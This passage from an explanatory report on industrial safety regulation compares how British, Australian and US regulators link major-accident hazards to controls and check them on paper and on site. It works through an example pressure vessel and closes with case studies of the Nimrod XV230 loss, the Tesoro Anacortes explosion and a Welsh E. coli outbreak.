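Selecting controls in this way gives operators and inspectors a short list to learn and check. US technical specifications are particularly close to a complete entry in a hazard log, because they combine a required level of performance with a test and a deadline for action. But controls left off the list have less protection, so much depends on who makes the selection and how. Selecting controls also takes a lot of the regulator's time, which is easier to justify for reactors, many of which share a design, than for chemical works, which may have little in common.

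### A wider duty, with the document as evidence

COMAH, the British regime for chemical sites, does not make the safety report itself enforceable in this way. The operator's central duty is to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, which HSE interprets as making the risks ALARP. The operator uses the safety report to show that it has done this. Departing from the report is not automatically an offence, so to prosecute the company over the weekend on V-101, the authorities would have to argue that a working trip was a necessary measure.

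The site's own figures would help them. Without the trip, the estimated frequency of a burst from a blocked outlet rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year. The company could answer that the vessel ran in this condition for only three days, during which the chance of a burst was less than 1 in a million:

0.0001 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0000008

In Australia, this calculation might persuade a court to reduce the fine, but it would not be a defence to operating contrary to the safety case. Under COMAH, it is relevant to whether there was a breach at all.

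The safety report can still create obligations in practice. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle point out that any safeguard an operator cites to support its account of an accident scenario is, by inference, safety critical. In their experience, the authorities ask to see the documents behind such claims. An operator that has described the trip as essential will find it hard to argue later that the site doesn't need it.

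An operator cannot reduce a general duty by writing less in the safety report. The duty still applies to hazards that the report omits and to controls that it describes vaguely. The operator can also adopt a better control without first changing a legal text. However, nobody can be sure exactly what the duty requires until an inspector or a court decides.

That decision may come after someone has been hurt. In 2010, more than four years after the explosion at the Buncefield depot, a jury convicted its operator, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, of breaching the COMAH duty. Inspectors can act earlier by ordering improvements or stopping dangerous work, and under COMAH the authorities must prohibit operation if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

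General duties also apply offshore, alongside the duty to follow the safety case. Baird Maritime's *Ensco Offshore UK fined following death of rig worker* describes a prosecution under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which protects people other than a company's own employees. Jason Thomas fell through a gap in the deck of the Valaris 121 rig in January 2023, after waves had dislodged a grating panel. HSE found that the company had not secured the panel as the manufacturer specified, and that later inspections had not checked the grating clips. HSE did not need to show that the rig's safety case covered them. Ensco pleaded guilty and was fined £267,000 in May 2026.

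The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, at sites that hold large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. The employer must have a team analyse the hazards of each process. It must then resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner, document how it did so and keep a written schedule for the resulting actions. OSHA lets an employer resolve a recommendation by declining it if the employer shows in writing that the recommendation rests on a factual error, is infeasible or is unnecessary for workers' safety, or that another measure would protect them well enough.

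The rule separately requires the employer to correct an equipment fault before using the equipment again, or "in a safe and timely manner" while taking the steps needed to keep the operation safe. A US site might therefore be able to run V-101 lawfully over the weekend with adequate temporary protection, but running it without any would be hard to defend.

This approach makes it hard for an employer to file a hazard analysis and ignore it, because an inspector can pick any recommendation and ask what happened to it. But the employer does not have to submit the analysis to OSHA for acceptance before starting work, and the rule contains no equivalent of ALARP. If a team recommends too little, the inspector has little to follow up.

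### Changing a control

Each regime also needs a way for operators to change controls lawfully. Most operators use a procedure called management of change, in which competent people assess and authorise a proposed change before anyone makes it. The US process safety rule, for example, requires the employer to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on health and safety, how long it will last, which operating procedures need to change and who must authorise it.

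The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. Technicians could replace the pressure sensor on V-101 with an identical one without following the procedure, but they would need to follow it to raise the trip setting from 9.2 to 9.6 bar. The relief valve may open at 9.7 bar, so the higher setting would leave the trip little time to act first.

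The regimes differ in which changes must wait for the regulator.

| Regime | What the operator can change by itself | What it must take to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, offshore | Less significant changes, through management of change | Significant changes that the safety case does not provide for, which need an accepted revision |
| Britain, offshore | Changes that are not "material" | Material changes, which must wait for acceptance of an updated safety case |
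| US reactors | Changes that meet the tests in a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, and leave the technical specifications alone | Any change to the technical specifications, which needs a licence amendment |
| US fuel plants | Replacement of a listed item with an equivalent, in most cases | Removal of a needed item without an equivalent, or alteration of one that is the sole protection against a serious accident sequence |
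| British nuclear sites | Modifications of low safety significance, under the site's own arrangements | More significant modifications, if ONR requires its agreement, and changes to any operating rule that ONR has approved |
| COMAH | Most changes | Advance notice of changes with significant consequences for major accident hazards, after a review of the safety report |
| US process safety rule | All changes, through a written procedure | Nothing before the change, but inspectors can examine the records |

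Deciding whether a change is material or minor can be difficult. OEUK's *Health & Safety*, a page from the British offshore industry's trade association, quotes HSE guidance that a material change is likely to be one that alters the basis on which HSE accepted the safety case. NOPSEMA defines a significant change in much the same way and leaves the operator to decide which changes qualify, although it is willing to discuss proposals. An operator under commercial pressure may be tempted to call a change minor.

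The Australian Government's *Offshore Oil and Gas Safety Review* had already included the topic "Control measures critical to safety and use of the management of change process". The 2024 regulations limit operators' discretion over when to revise a safety case by linking the duty to revise to the list of critical controls. The Government considers management of change suitable for a temporary, short-term change with equivalent or better controls in the meantime, but not for making a long-term change without the regulator's acceptance. An operator must also submit a revision if a series of planned modifications would together significantly change the overall risk of a major accident, even if no single modification would require one.

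Sometimes an operator needs to depart from a rule without changing it permanently. NOPSEMA can give written consent to work that differs from the safety case, but only if it is satisfied that this will not create a significant new risk or significantly increase an existing one. A defendant who relies on this consent must produce evidence of it. At a US reactor, staff may depart from a licence condition in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate action that the licence allows. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Neither provision would have covered V-101 on the Friday evening, because the manager had no consent and could have shut the vessel down safely.

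### Whether binding detail prevents improvement

Critics argue that binding detail discourages improvement, because an operator that must ask permission before installing a better control may keep the old one, or commit to less in the first place. Australian experience gives this argument some support. Under the previous regulations, every accepted revision started its own five-year review cycle. According to the Australian Government, this led to unnecessary reviews of many small technical revisions. The 2024 regulations replaced these cycles with a single cycle that runs from the date NOPSEMA first accepted the safety case.

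Drafters can avoid part of the problem by binding the required performance instead of the design. If the performance standard for V-101 only requires the supply valve to close within 10 seconds, the operator can fit any valve that meets it, subject to its usual checks. The operator might have to revise a standard that named a particular model of valve to fit a better one.

Larger changes need a revised safety case. NOPSEMA has 30 days to decide on the revision, but it can set a longer timetable if it cannot decide by then. It may also ask for more information or let the operator resubmit. If it rejects the revision, the previous safety case stays in force. This procedure can delay an improvement, and the operator may decide that a small gain is not worth the effort when a control already works well. The delay also gives the regulator time to spot a supposed improvement that would make the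 facility less safe.

The failed trip on V-101 is a different case, because the manager wanted to keep producing, not to improve anything. In *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), NOPSEMA wants the person in charge to have the authority to shut down immediately when a critical control fails, before any formal assessment. Continuing with an impaired critical control and without adequate additional controls may count as operating contrary to the safety case. NOPSEMA also warns operators not to use a risk assessment to justify a decision they have already made to continue.

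A planned response written into the safety case would have helped here. NOPSEMA recommends, but does not require, such plans for foreseeable failures like a faulty emergency shutdown valve or an unavailable fire pump or lifeboat. For V-101, the team might have decided that the vessel could run at a lower supply pressure while the trip was out of service, which would have given the company a lawful alternative to a weekend shutdown.

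Contingency plans can answer much of the objection, but an operator could also use them to weaken a control. A plan that is adequate when one control fails may be inadequate when two do, so NOPSEMA requires operators to reassess the combined risk when they put a plan into effect. Plans also need time limits. In NOPSEMA's fire pump example, one pump may be out of service for planned maintenance, but the performance standard must state the maximum time. In another example, one of three pressure sensors may stay faulty "until repaired", provided that staff check the others more often. Without a repair deadline, an operator could run for months with less protection and still comply with its performance standard. The entry for the alarm on V-101 avoids this by letting a second operator stand in for the alarm for only 24 hours, after which the shift manager must shut the vessel down.

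## How regulators test the link on paper and on site

The trip on V-101 could be disconnected without anyone noticing, even if the hazard log describes it perfectly and the law requires the operator to keep it working. Regulators look for such gaps in two stages. An assessor first reads the safety case and judges whether its controls would deal with the hazards it identifies. An inspector then visits the site to see whether those controls exist and work.

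### The two fundamental criteria for British safety reports

British assessors judge COMAH safety reports against published criteria, two of which concern the link between hazards and controls. Criterion 5.1 in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* calls for "a clear link between the measures taken and the major accident hazards described". Under criterion 5.2, the operator should "demonstrate how the measures taken will prevent foreseeable failures" that could lead to major accidents.

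For V-101, the operator meets criterion 5.1 by linking the trip to the blocked outlet. To meet criterion 5.2, it must also explain why the trip would work, for example how quickly the supply valve closes and how often technicians test it. A report that described an excellent maintenance programme for every trip on the site, but didn't explain which accident each trip prevents, would fail criterion 5.1.

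Evans, who presented the criteria for HSE shortly before COMAH took effect, calls these two criteria fundamental and treats all other technical criteria as subordinate. An operator must show that it has taken the necessary measures and that its plant is adequately safe and reliable. HSE considered these demonstrations so closely linked that it wrote one set of detailed criteria for both, arranged by the stages of a plant's life: design, construction, operation, maintenance and modification. An assessor must know which accident a measure should prevent before using the detailed criteria to help decide whether it will work.

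HSE piloted the draft criteria on safety reports volunteered by four sites: Elf's terminal at Flotta, ISC's site at Hythe, BP Chemicals at Hull and British Gas Transco's site at Cheltenham. HSE gave the sites early drafts, then had their reports assessed by teams similar to those that would later handle statutory ones. The conclusion was that the technical criteria were "about right". The main criticism was that every report seemed to have to meet every criterion, even though some criteria would not apply to some sites. HSE amended the criteria where it thought appropriate and accepted that assessors needed more guidance on using them. Assessors would still have to judge which criteria applied and how much weight to give each one.

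The pilot was a reasonable trial of the procedure but a weak test of whether the criteria identify unsafe sites. All four sites had volunteered and had seen the criteria in advance. One member of the group that drafted the criteria was on secondment from a petrochemical company and was also helping to write that company's report for the pilot. Evans reports no comparison of two teams' verdicts on the same safety report.

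The fundamental criteria have barely changed. Their numbers differ because the current manual, for the 2015 regulations, has separate chapters for different engineering disciplines. In HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, criterion 12.1 has the same wording as the old 5.1, and criterion 12.2 differs from 5.2 mainly in replacing "demonstrate" with "show". According to HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*, the content assessors look for has not changed.

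Assessors now record each criterion as "met", "not met", "not relevant" or "previously met". The "not relevant" grade deals with the pilot's main criticism. A criterion is "met" if the report includes all the relevant descriptions and supporting information, so the grade is only weak evidence of the plant's condition. "Previously met" means an earlier assessor recorded the criterion as met, which saves time but can leave an old mistake uncorrected.

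The assessor leaves criterion 12.2 until last because it is in effect a summary of the others. HSE then expects the assessor to decide how much any failures matter to the overall argument, what the operator should improve, and which points an inspector should follow up on site and how soon.

### Following an accident scenario to its controls

A large site can have too many possible accidents to analyse each in detail, so the operator chooses a representative set and the assessor checks the choice. The Tank Storage Association's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment MHHHRA for COMAH*, a presentation by HSE and industry, says that the operator may group chains of events that rely on the same safety systems, and that it should record a simple explanation for any scenario it screens out.

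On V-101, a blocked outlet and a failed pressure controller could form one group if the alarm, trip and relief valve all protect against both. An external fire needs its own group for the same reason it needs its own entry in the hazard log.

HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, written under the earlier COMAH regulations, shows how an assessor records a gap. Under criterion 3.3, the operator should identify all potential major accidents and define "a representative and sufficient set" for analysis. In the specimen entry, the report omits the catastrophic failure of a vessel with the loss of all its contents. The assessor cites the page and paragraph, records that the report fails the criterion and asks for more information. If the assessor missed this omission, they could find no fault in the rest of the report, because they would not look for controls against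 the missing accident.

The depth of the analysis depends on the worst possible consequences and on the risk that remains with the controls in place. HSE tells assessors to consider the quantity and properties of the substances, the number of people on site, and how close homes, schools and hospitals are. A qualitative assessment based on recognised codes may be enough for a low-hazard site, but assessors expect more quantitative analysis as the hazard increases.

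After accepting the set of scenarios, the assessor follows each one through the report. The relevant passages may be far apart, because operators can structure their reports as they like and one control may appear in several arguments. For V-101, a mechanical assessor might look for a table of operating pressures, design limits and relief valve settings, then for evidence that someone bench-tests the valve. HSE gives both as examples of useful content. It also wants assessors to look for a link between the analysis of each hazard and the choice of measures, and for evidence that the operator considered elimination before mitigation.

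*Key Elements of Risk Decisions in the Control of Major Accidents Hazards* (Rushton, 2003) sets out four steps that a report should cover. The operator identifies the possible major accidents, estimates their frequency and consequences, decides whether the overall risk is tolerable, and justifies not doing more to reduce it. Rushton, an HSE specialist, found that reports often omitted the later steps or only implied them. When regulators objected, many operators assumed the regulators wanted more calculations, but extra detail could not make up for a missing step.

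Operators often stated how reliable a protective system was without explaining how reliable it needed to be. An operator might report that the trip on V-101 fails no more than 1 time in 100. The assessor can't tell whether this is good enough without the rest of the calculation for a blocked outlet and the operator's target risk. Rushton also says that an operator that has identified a reasonably practicable measure cannot satisfy the regulator by promising to install it later.

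Rushton offers two explanations for why an operator might be unable to write down how it makes such decisions. The charitable one is that individual staff know how, but their knowledge has not become part of the company's procedures. The other is that nobody has made the decisions. An assessor reading only the documents may find it hard to tell which is true.

### What NOPSEMA always examines and what it samples

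NOPSEMA's *Safety Case Assessment Policy* (2025) separates the parts of a safety case that assessors always examine in detail from the topics they sample. They always check the operator's list of safety-critical controls and the evidence that its formal safety assessment meets the requirements of section 2.5 for hazards, risks and controls. They also always examine the workforce's part in developing and using the safety case, and the safety management system, which must be comprehensive and integrated and provide for reducing risks to ALARP.

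NOPSEMA accepts that its assessors cannot examine every aspect of even these subjects, so they sample the rest. For a new safety case or a five-yearly revision, they choose at least three topics, at least two of which should concern specific major accident events where possible. They may choose fewer if the safety case covers only a small part of a facility's life and few such events. When choosing, they consider the level of risk, uncertainty, new technology and the results of earlier assessments, inspections and investigations. For example, if inspectors had found overdue trip tests at a facility, overpressure of its gas vessels would be a sensible topic.

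With other revisions, assessors concentrate on what has changed. This saves time, but a small change can expose an old weakness. NOPSEMA therefore reserves the right to request a revision of the safety case already in force, as well as to reject the new one. In each five-yearly revision, the operator must also describe how it will maintain its controls, in enough detail for the assessor to understand how the management system works in practice.

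The assessor generally assumes that the information in the safety case is correct. HSE's *COMAH Safety reports* explains that British assessors similarly rely on "prima facie evidence", meaning evidence accepted at face value unless something contradicts it. This is practical because assessors cannot test a valve from an office, but it also means that a well-written false statement can pass the desk assessment.

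The safety case also has to contain enough for the assessor to judge it. Under NOPSEMA's *Safety case content and level of detail* (2022), written for the previous regulations, a safety case must meet the content requirements without relying on other documents. An operator cannot simply refer the assessor to a maintenance database, but it can describe how it tests the trip on V-101 and keep the individual results on site, where an inspector can look at them.

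### From the document to the hardware

Where an operator can identify no further measures, HSE leaves it to inspectors to check that all the necessary controls are in place and sufficiently reliable. Suppose an inspector visits the V-101 site and chooses entry H-14, the blocked outlet, from the hazard log. The entry lists an alarm, a trip and a relief valve. The inspector starts with the trip and finds its performance standard, which requires the supply valve to close within 10 seconds at 9.2 bar.

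Next, the inspector asks for the record of the last test. The trip is logged as having passed on 12 June 2026, but the technician's record should also give the pressure at which the trip acted and the time the valve took to close. The inspector looks for the result from before any adjustment. If the valve took 25 seconds to close on the first attempt, and the technician then lubricated it and repeated the test, the logged pass refers only to the second attempt. The trip may have been below its standard for months, and a yearly test may be too infrequent.

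The inspector then goes to the vessel and checks that the tags on the sensor and supply valve match the record. The inspector also checks for a bypass left on after maintenance and for a closed hand valve between the vessel and sensor PT-101. A closed valve would trap gas at the old pressure, so the sensor would read normal while the pressure in the vessel rose. If production allows, the inspector can watch a full test. If not, the inspector can attend the next scheduled test or examine the control system's own record of the last one.

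The alarm and relief valve need the same treatment. An inspector who follows all three controls for one hazard can spot shared parts, such as the single sensor that the alarm and trip once used. An inspector who checked only the trip on V-101 and only the alarm on another vessel could find both in good order and miss a part shared by the two controls on V-101.

Inspectors can interview staff to find out whether a written rule works in practice. They ask the control room operator what to do when the alarm sounds at 8.5 bar, and the shift manager what happens if the trip fails on a Friday evening. The log requires a shutdown, so if the manager would instead phone the engineer and keep running until Monday, the site has a rule that its staff don't follow. Inspectors should also ask about the last real failure, because production records will show whether the vessel stopped.

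It also helps to start from the equipment and work back to the document. The inspector can point to a valve, a temporary clamp or a new pipe near the vessel and ask which hazard it concerns and where the log mentions it. This can reveal equipment that workers added after the safety case was written, or a control that everyone relies on but nobody listed. An inspector who starts only from the document will tend to miss these.

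### Independent verification offshore

Inspectors visit an offshore installation only occasionally, so British law also requires continuing independent checks. Under the 2015 offshore safety case regulations, the duty holder keeps a record of the installation's safety-critical elements and invites an independent, competent verifier to comment on it. The duty holder must also have a written verification scheme, under which verifiers examine the elements, witness tests and review records to confirm that each element is suitable and remains in good condition.

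A verifier may work for the duty holder, but cannot check work they were responsible for if this might compromise their objectivity. The verifier must also be sufficiently independent of the managers in charge of the equipment. Many duty holders hire a specialist inspection company as the verifier. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has about the list of safety-critical elements, and act appropriately on the verifier's advice.

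Verification covers far more equipment than a regulator's inspection, because the verifier can work through the whole list over time. But the duty holder pays the verifier, who has no legal power to stop production and may confirm that a control meets a performance standard that is itself too lenient. HSE inspectors can examine the verification records, and a reservation left open for two years is a good place to start.

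Australia has a related procedure called validation, in which an independent person gives NOPSEMA a statement about the design and construction of a new or significantly changed facility. NOPSEMA checks whether the validator meets its criteria. If NOPSEMA does not receive an adequate statement within 60 days of completing its own assessment, it ordinarily rejects the safety case, but it may allow more time. Unlike British verification, which continues throughout the installation's life, validation gives assurance before work starts.

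### What inspectors found in Key Programme 3

British inspectors tested offshore installations in this way between 2004 and 2007 under HSE's Key Programme 3, which covered asset integrity, meaning the ability of equipment to do its job while preventing major accidents. They visited nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total, including fixed platforms, floating production vessels and mobile drilling rigs. HSE targeted the inspections rather than sampling at random, so the results do not give an exact failure rate for the whole industry.

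The inspectors used a common template that covered the maintenance of safety-critical elements, the backlog of overdue work, how managers approved delays and what information reached senior managers. They also examined the physical condition of the plant and looked at tests of important controls, such as emergency shutdown valves and water deluge systems. They rated each topic green for compliance, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and red for a major failing.

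HSE published the results in November 2007. Performance varied widely across the industry, and often between installations owned by the same company. Companies often did not understand the state of their plant because they had complicated ways of classifying and recording equipment that was defective or overdue for maintenance. Many senior managers made too little use of the information they had about the condition of equipment and gave maintenance too low a priority.

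HSE concluded that companies could improve considerably without major capital spending, through better planning and training and clear performance standards in their test and maintenance routines. These installations were already operating under safety cases that HSE had accepted, so acceptance had not ensured that operators knew whether their controls worked, which is the third of the four questions.

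HSE reviewed progress in 2009 and found that the industry had improved but had more to do. A later inspection programme, Key Programme 4, covered ageing installations and reported in 2014. HSE found good practice in leadership and management but wanted operators to do more to forecast how their equipment would deteriorate. An operator may have a complete record of every control's current condition and still be unprepared for its condition in five years.

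### What a regulator does about a broken link

The regulator's response depends partly on whether the fault is in the document or in the plant. HSE distinguishes between a "significant omission" in a safety report and a potential "serious deficiency" in the site's measures. In the mechanical chapter, one example of an omission is a failure to explain how the operator identified causes such as corrosion. Examples of potential serious deficiencies include having no planned maintenance and inspection of critical equipment, and no procedure to assess how a modification might weaken it.

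An operator can correct an omission by supplying the missing information, if it has it. NOPSEMA formally accepts safety cases, whereas HSE and its partner agencies send the operator their conclusions on a COMAH safety report without formally accepting it. An existing site normally keeps running while it deals with any gaps, but a new site has to wait for the conclusions before starting construction and again before starting operation.

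NOPSEMA normally asks an operator for further written information no more than twice for a new safety case, allowing at least 30 days each time, and no more than once for a revision, allowing at least 10 days. If it cannot reach a decision, it treats that as a sign of a poor safety case and prefers refusing the case to asking more questions. It accepts a safety case with conditions only in exceptional circumstances and with its chief executive's agreement.

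Before NOPSEMA finally rejects a safety case, it gives the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit it, which NOPSEMA interprets as 180 days or fewer. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA does not have to allow another attempt, although the operator can make a new submission. When NOPSEMA rejects a revision for the second time, it also considers whether to withdraw its acceptance of the safety case in force.

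Inspectors in both countries can issue notices for faults in the plant. In Britain, an improvement notice orders the operator to remedy a breach of the law and must allow at least 21 days to do so. A prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious personal injury. It can take effect at once, and the inspector does not have to identify a breach of the law to issue it. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice usually stays in force during an appeal.

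The following examples apply these responses to V-101. An inspector would have some discretion in each case.

| What the regulator finds | Likely response |
|---|---|
| The COMAH safety report lists the trip but does not explain which causes of overpressure it covers | A request for further information |
| An Australian operator still cannot explain this after NOPSEMA's usual number of requests | Refusal, with an opportunity to resubmit |
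| Technicians often test the trip late because the maintenance system does not schedule it properly | An improvement notice |
| The trip has failed, and the operator is running the vessel without adequate alternative protection | A prohibition notice |

A regulator can respond too mildly by treating every fault as a gap in the paperwork. If an operator answers a request about the trip with a better description, the assessor may mark the criterion as met, but someone still needs to check that the description is true. HSE's instruction to recommend follow-up inspections helps if an inspector carries them out.

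### How much a sample can miss

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that a site has 40 critical controls, of which 4 have a fault that an inspector would recognise. If the inspector picks 3 controls at random, the chance of missing all 4 faulty ones is:

(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) × (34 ÷ 38) ≈ 0.72

The inspector would therefore find nothing wrong in about 7 visits out of 10. If the inspector checked 10 controls, the chance of missing every fault would fall to about 30%. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a fault, the inspector would have to check 21 of the 40 controls. Few inspectors have time to check that many thoroughly in a single visit.

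Regulators improve their odds of finding a fault by choosing topics with a high risk or a poor history. But a targeted sample cannot show how common a fault is elsewhere on the site. Operators may also learn which topics interest the regulator and prepare those best. Adding one randomly chosen topic would make this harder.

An inspector also has to choose between depth and breadth. Tracing three controls for one hazard can reveal that they share a sensor, while checking one control for each of three hazards can reveal that late testing is common. If the first control fails, the reason should guide what the inspector checks next. A trip missing from the maintenance schedule is a reason to check the schedule for all the other trips, but a single damaged cable may not indicate a wider problem.

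Samples also go out of date, because someone may bypass the trip days after an inspector watches it close. Offshore operators usually know that an inspector is coming, because the visit requires a helicopter and a bed, and can tidy up beforehand. Old test results and production records are harder to make look better at short notice than the plant itself.

Outsiders can seldom repeat the assessment. Under NOPSEMA's *Assessment Policy* (2024), submissions are confidential unless the law requires or authorises disclosure or the company agrees to it. Confidentiality may encourage operators to be frank about their weaknesses, but it means the public has to rely on the regulator's choice of sample and its judgement.

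### A checklist for tracing one hazard

A reader can do steps 1 to 4 of the following sequence with the document alone, but the later steps also require access to the site.

1. Choose a hazard that could cause a major accident, preferably one with a recent change, overdue work or an earlier failure. Check that the operator has not left out a worse accident involving the same equipment.
2. Choose one cause and list every control that the document claims for it. Remove any that the operator has only planned.
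3. Find the explanation of why these controls are enough. It should state how far each one needs to reduce the risk, as well as how reliable it is.
4. Read each control's performance standard and write down the pass mark. If there isn't one, record the control as untestable.
5. Ask for the original test records, including results from before any repair or adjustment. Compare the dates with the required intervals.
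6. Find the hardware, match its tags to the records and look for bypasses, closed hand valves and undocumented changes.
7. Watch a test or drill that includes the final action, such as the closure of the supply valve.
8. Look for anything that the controls share, including sensors, power supplies and the technician who calibrates them.
9. Ask the people on shift what they would do if a control failed. Compare their answers with the written rule and with what happened last time.
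10. Read the independent verifier's comments, if there are any, and check what the operator did about them.
11. Pick a piece of equipment nearby and trace it back to the hazard log.
12. If any step fails, find out why, and check other controls that could have the same fault. If the failure leaves people in serious danger, ask the person in charge to stop the activity before going on with the checklist.

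## How the link breaks, and what safety cases achieve

Tracing a hazard to its controls works only if somebody checks the records. The independent adviser on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Nimrod and killed 14 people. The manufacturer had listed the fire hazard but not properly assessed it. At an American refinery, the teams that analysed hazards counted on safeguards without checking them. In South Wales, a butcher falsified records meant to show that his meat was safe.

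### Nimrod XV230: a hazard without a control

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, and within another minute the fire had breached the pressure hull (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The crew turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land.

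The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in an enclosed space called a dry bay. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he put the pipes' temperature at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had created this arrangement in stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the danger had existed for years when work on the safety case began in 2001.

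Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, including types that had been flying for decades. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases for the Nimrod. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work cost about £400,000 in total.

According to the Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the resulting log "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and entry H73, the danger of fire around the hot-air duct, was in both. For many of the unresolved hazards, the company had added only a vague recommendation for further work.

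Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left unresolved. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had been inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

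The project team then had to classify the outstanding risks. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. A press report of the inquest, posted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion*, suggests how this happened. At a meeting in August 2004, those present graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". The officer who led the project team told the coroner that they should have graded it higher and taken further action. Three months later, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture was a reason to reopen H73, just as a failed test reopens entry H-14 for V-101.

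Asking the first of the four questions, whether the operator has named a specific control, would have exposed the fault. An assessor could have sorted the log by status, opened H73 and looked for the control meant to keep fuel away from the duct or put out a fire. The safety case did not address the missing fire suppression.

An assessor who arrived after the project team had finished would have had a harder job, because the entry no longer looked incomplete. But "Tolerable" describes the size of a risk and names no control, so the assessor would still have had reason to ask for the evidence behind it. Relevant evidence included the rupture on XV227 and the fleet's history of fuel leaks, which nobody was monitoring for trends. The assessor could also have asked the engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based. They had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

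Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They were also short of time and money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% over about five years. Reorganisation removed a layer of senior supervision above the project team's leader, who said he felt "abandoned". An internal review in 1998 had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, but officials had dismissed it as emotive "crew-room level" comment.

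Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. The Ministry of Defence apologised and accepted that it had failed in its duty in key areas. By then it had stopped air-to-air refuelling of the fleet.

### Anacortes: a control that nobody checked

American refineries analyse their hazards under the process safety rule but do not write safety cases. Teams at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, had analysed its hazards repeatedly before a heat exchanger ruptured on 2 April 2010. The explosion and fire killed seven workers.

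The exchanger was made of carbon steel and handled hydrogen at high temperature. Under those conditions, hydrogen can enter the steel and cause tiny cracks, a process called high-temperature hydrogen attack. The damage depends on the temperature, so the refinery relied on keeping the steel within a range it believed to be safe.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) that the refinery's hazard analyses cited "only judgment-based safeguards". The teams had not verified whether the safeguards they listed were effective. This was also true of earlier analyses by the previous owner, a Shell company. Data on actual operating conditions were not readily available, and the refinery did not require technical experts to prove that its safeguards worked. The CSB itself analysed the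 broken metal and modelled the conditions in the exchangers.

The investigators concluded that the refinery's culture "required proof of danger rather than proof of effective safety implementation". A commenter on the draft report asked what evidence supported this, since the CSB had already found that Tesoro assumed the temperatures were acceptable. The CSB replied that nobody had ever done a detailed analysis to verify the design temperatures on which the protection relied. In a statement quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2014), Tesoro disagreed with several findings and objected to an "inaccurate depiction of our process safety culture". Claims about culture are hard to prove or disprove, but Tesoro could have refuted the much narrower finding about temperatures by producing such an analysis.

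The third of the four questions, whether the operator has recorded the control's present status, would have exposed this gap. An assessor would have needed to compare the exchangers' temperature records with the limit for the steel. Without records, the assessor could not have credited the control. Good records would have shown that the steel was within its limit, but the limit itself could still have been wrong, so the assessor would also have needed evidence for the limit and inspections of the metal.

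A better steel would have reduced the refinery's reliance on temperature. In *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso*, the chairman complained that the rules did not require companies to install materials resistant to this kind of attack. The CSB wanted the US Environmental Protection Agency to require companies to analyze inherently safer designs, to reduce the risk of major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

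The refinery also had no limit on how many people could be near the exchangers, which had a history of leaking and where workers gathered during start-up. According to the CSB, fewer people would have died if Tesoro had dealt with the leaks and decided in advance which workers were essential. If a manager writes down a maximum number, an inspector can check it without knowing any metallurgy, by counting the people present at the next start-up.

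The CSB also recommended that Washington State require refineries to document how effective their safeguards are, and that technically competent regulators examine the companies' safety reviews. Because no regulator had to accept the hazard analyses in advance, the refinery's own staff were the main people who could notice that the evidence was missing.

### South Wales: a record that was untrue

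Food businesses manage hazards with a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A business works out what could make its food unsafe at each step of production, then identifies the critical control points, which are the steps where it must prevent or remove the danger. For each one, it sets a measurable limit, checks that it is meeting the limit, decides what to do if it isn't, and keeps records.

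A HACCP plan therefore has much in common with a hazard log. John Tudor and Son, a butcher's business in Bridgend run by William Tudor, had a HACCP plan in September 2005, when its cooked meat caused what was then the largest outbreak of the bacterium *E. coli* O157 in Wales. Many of the victims were children who had eaten the meat at school. Craft Butchers' *Pennington reports on Ecoli O157 outbreak in Wales* (2009) says the outbreak affected 44 schools and put 31 people in hospital. The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak* gives a total of 157 cases, including a five-year-old boy who died.

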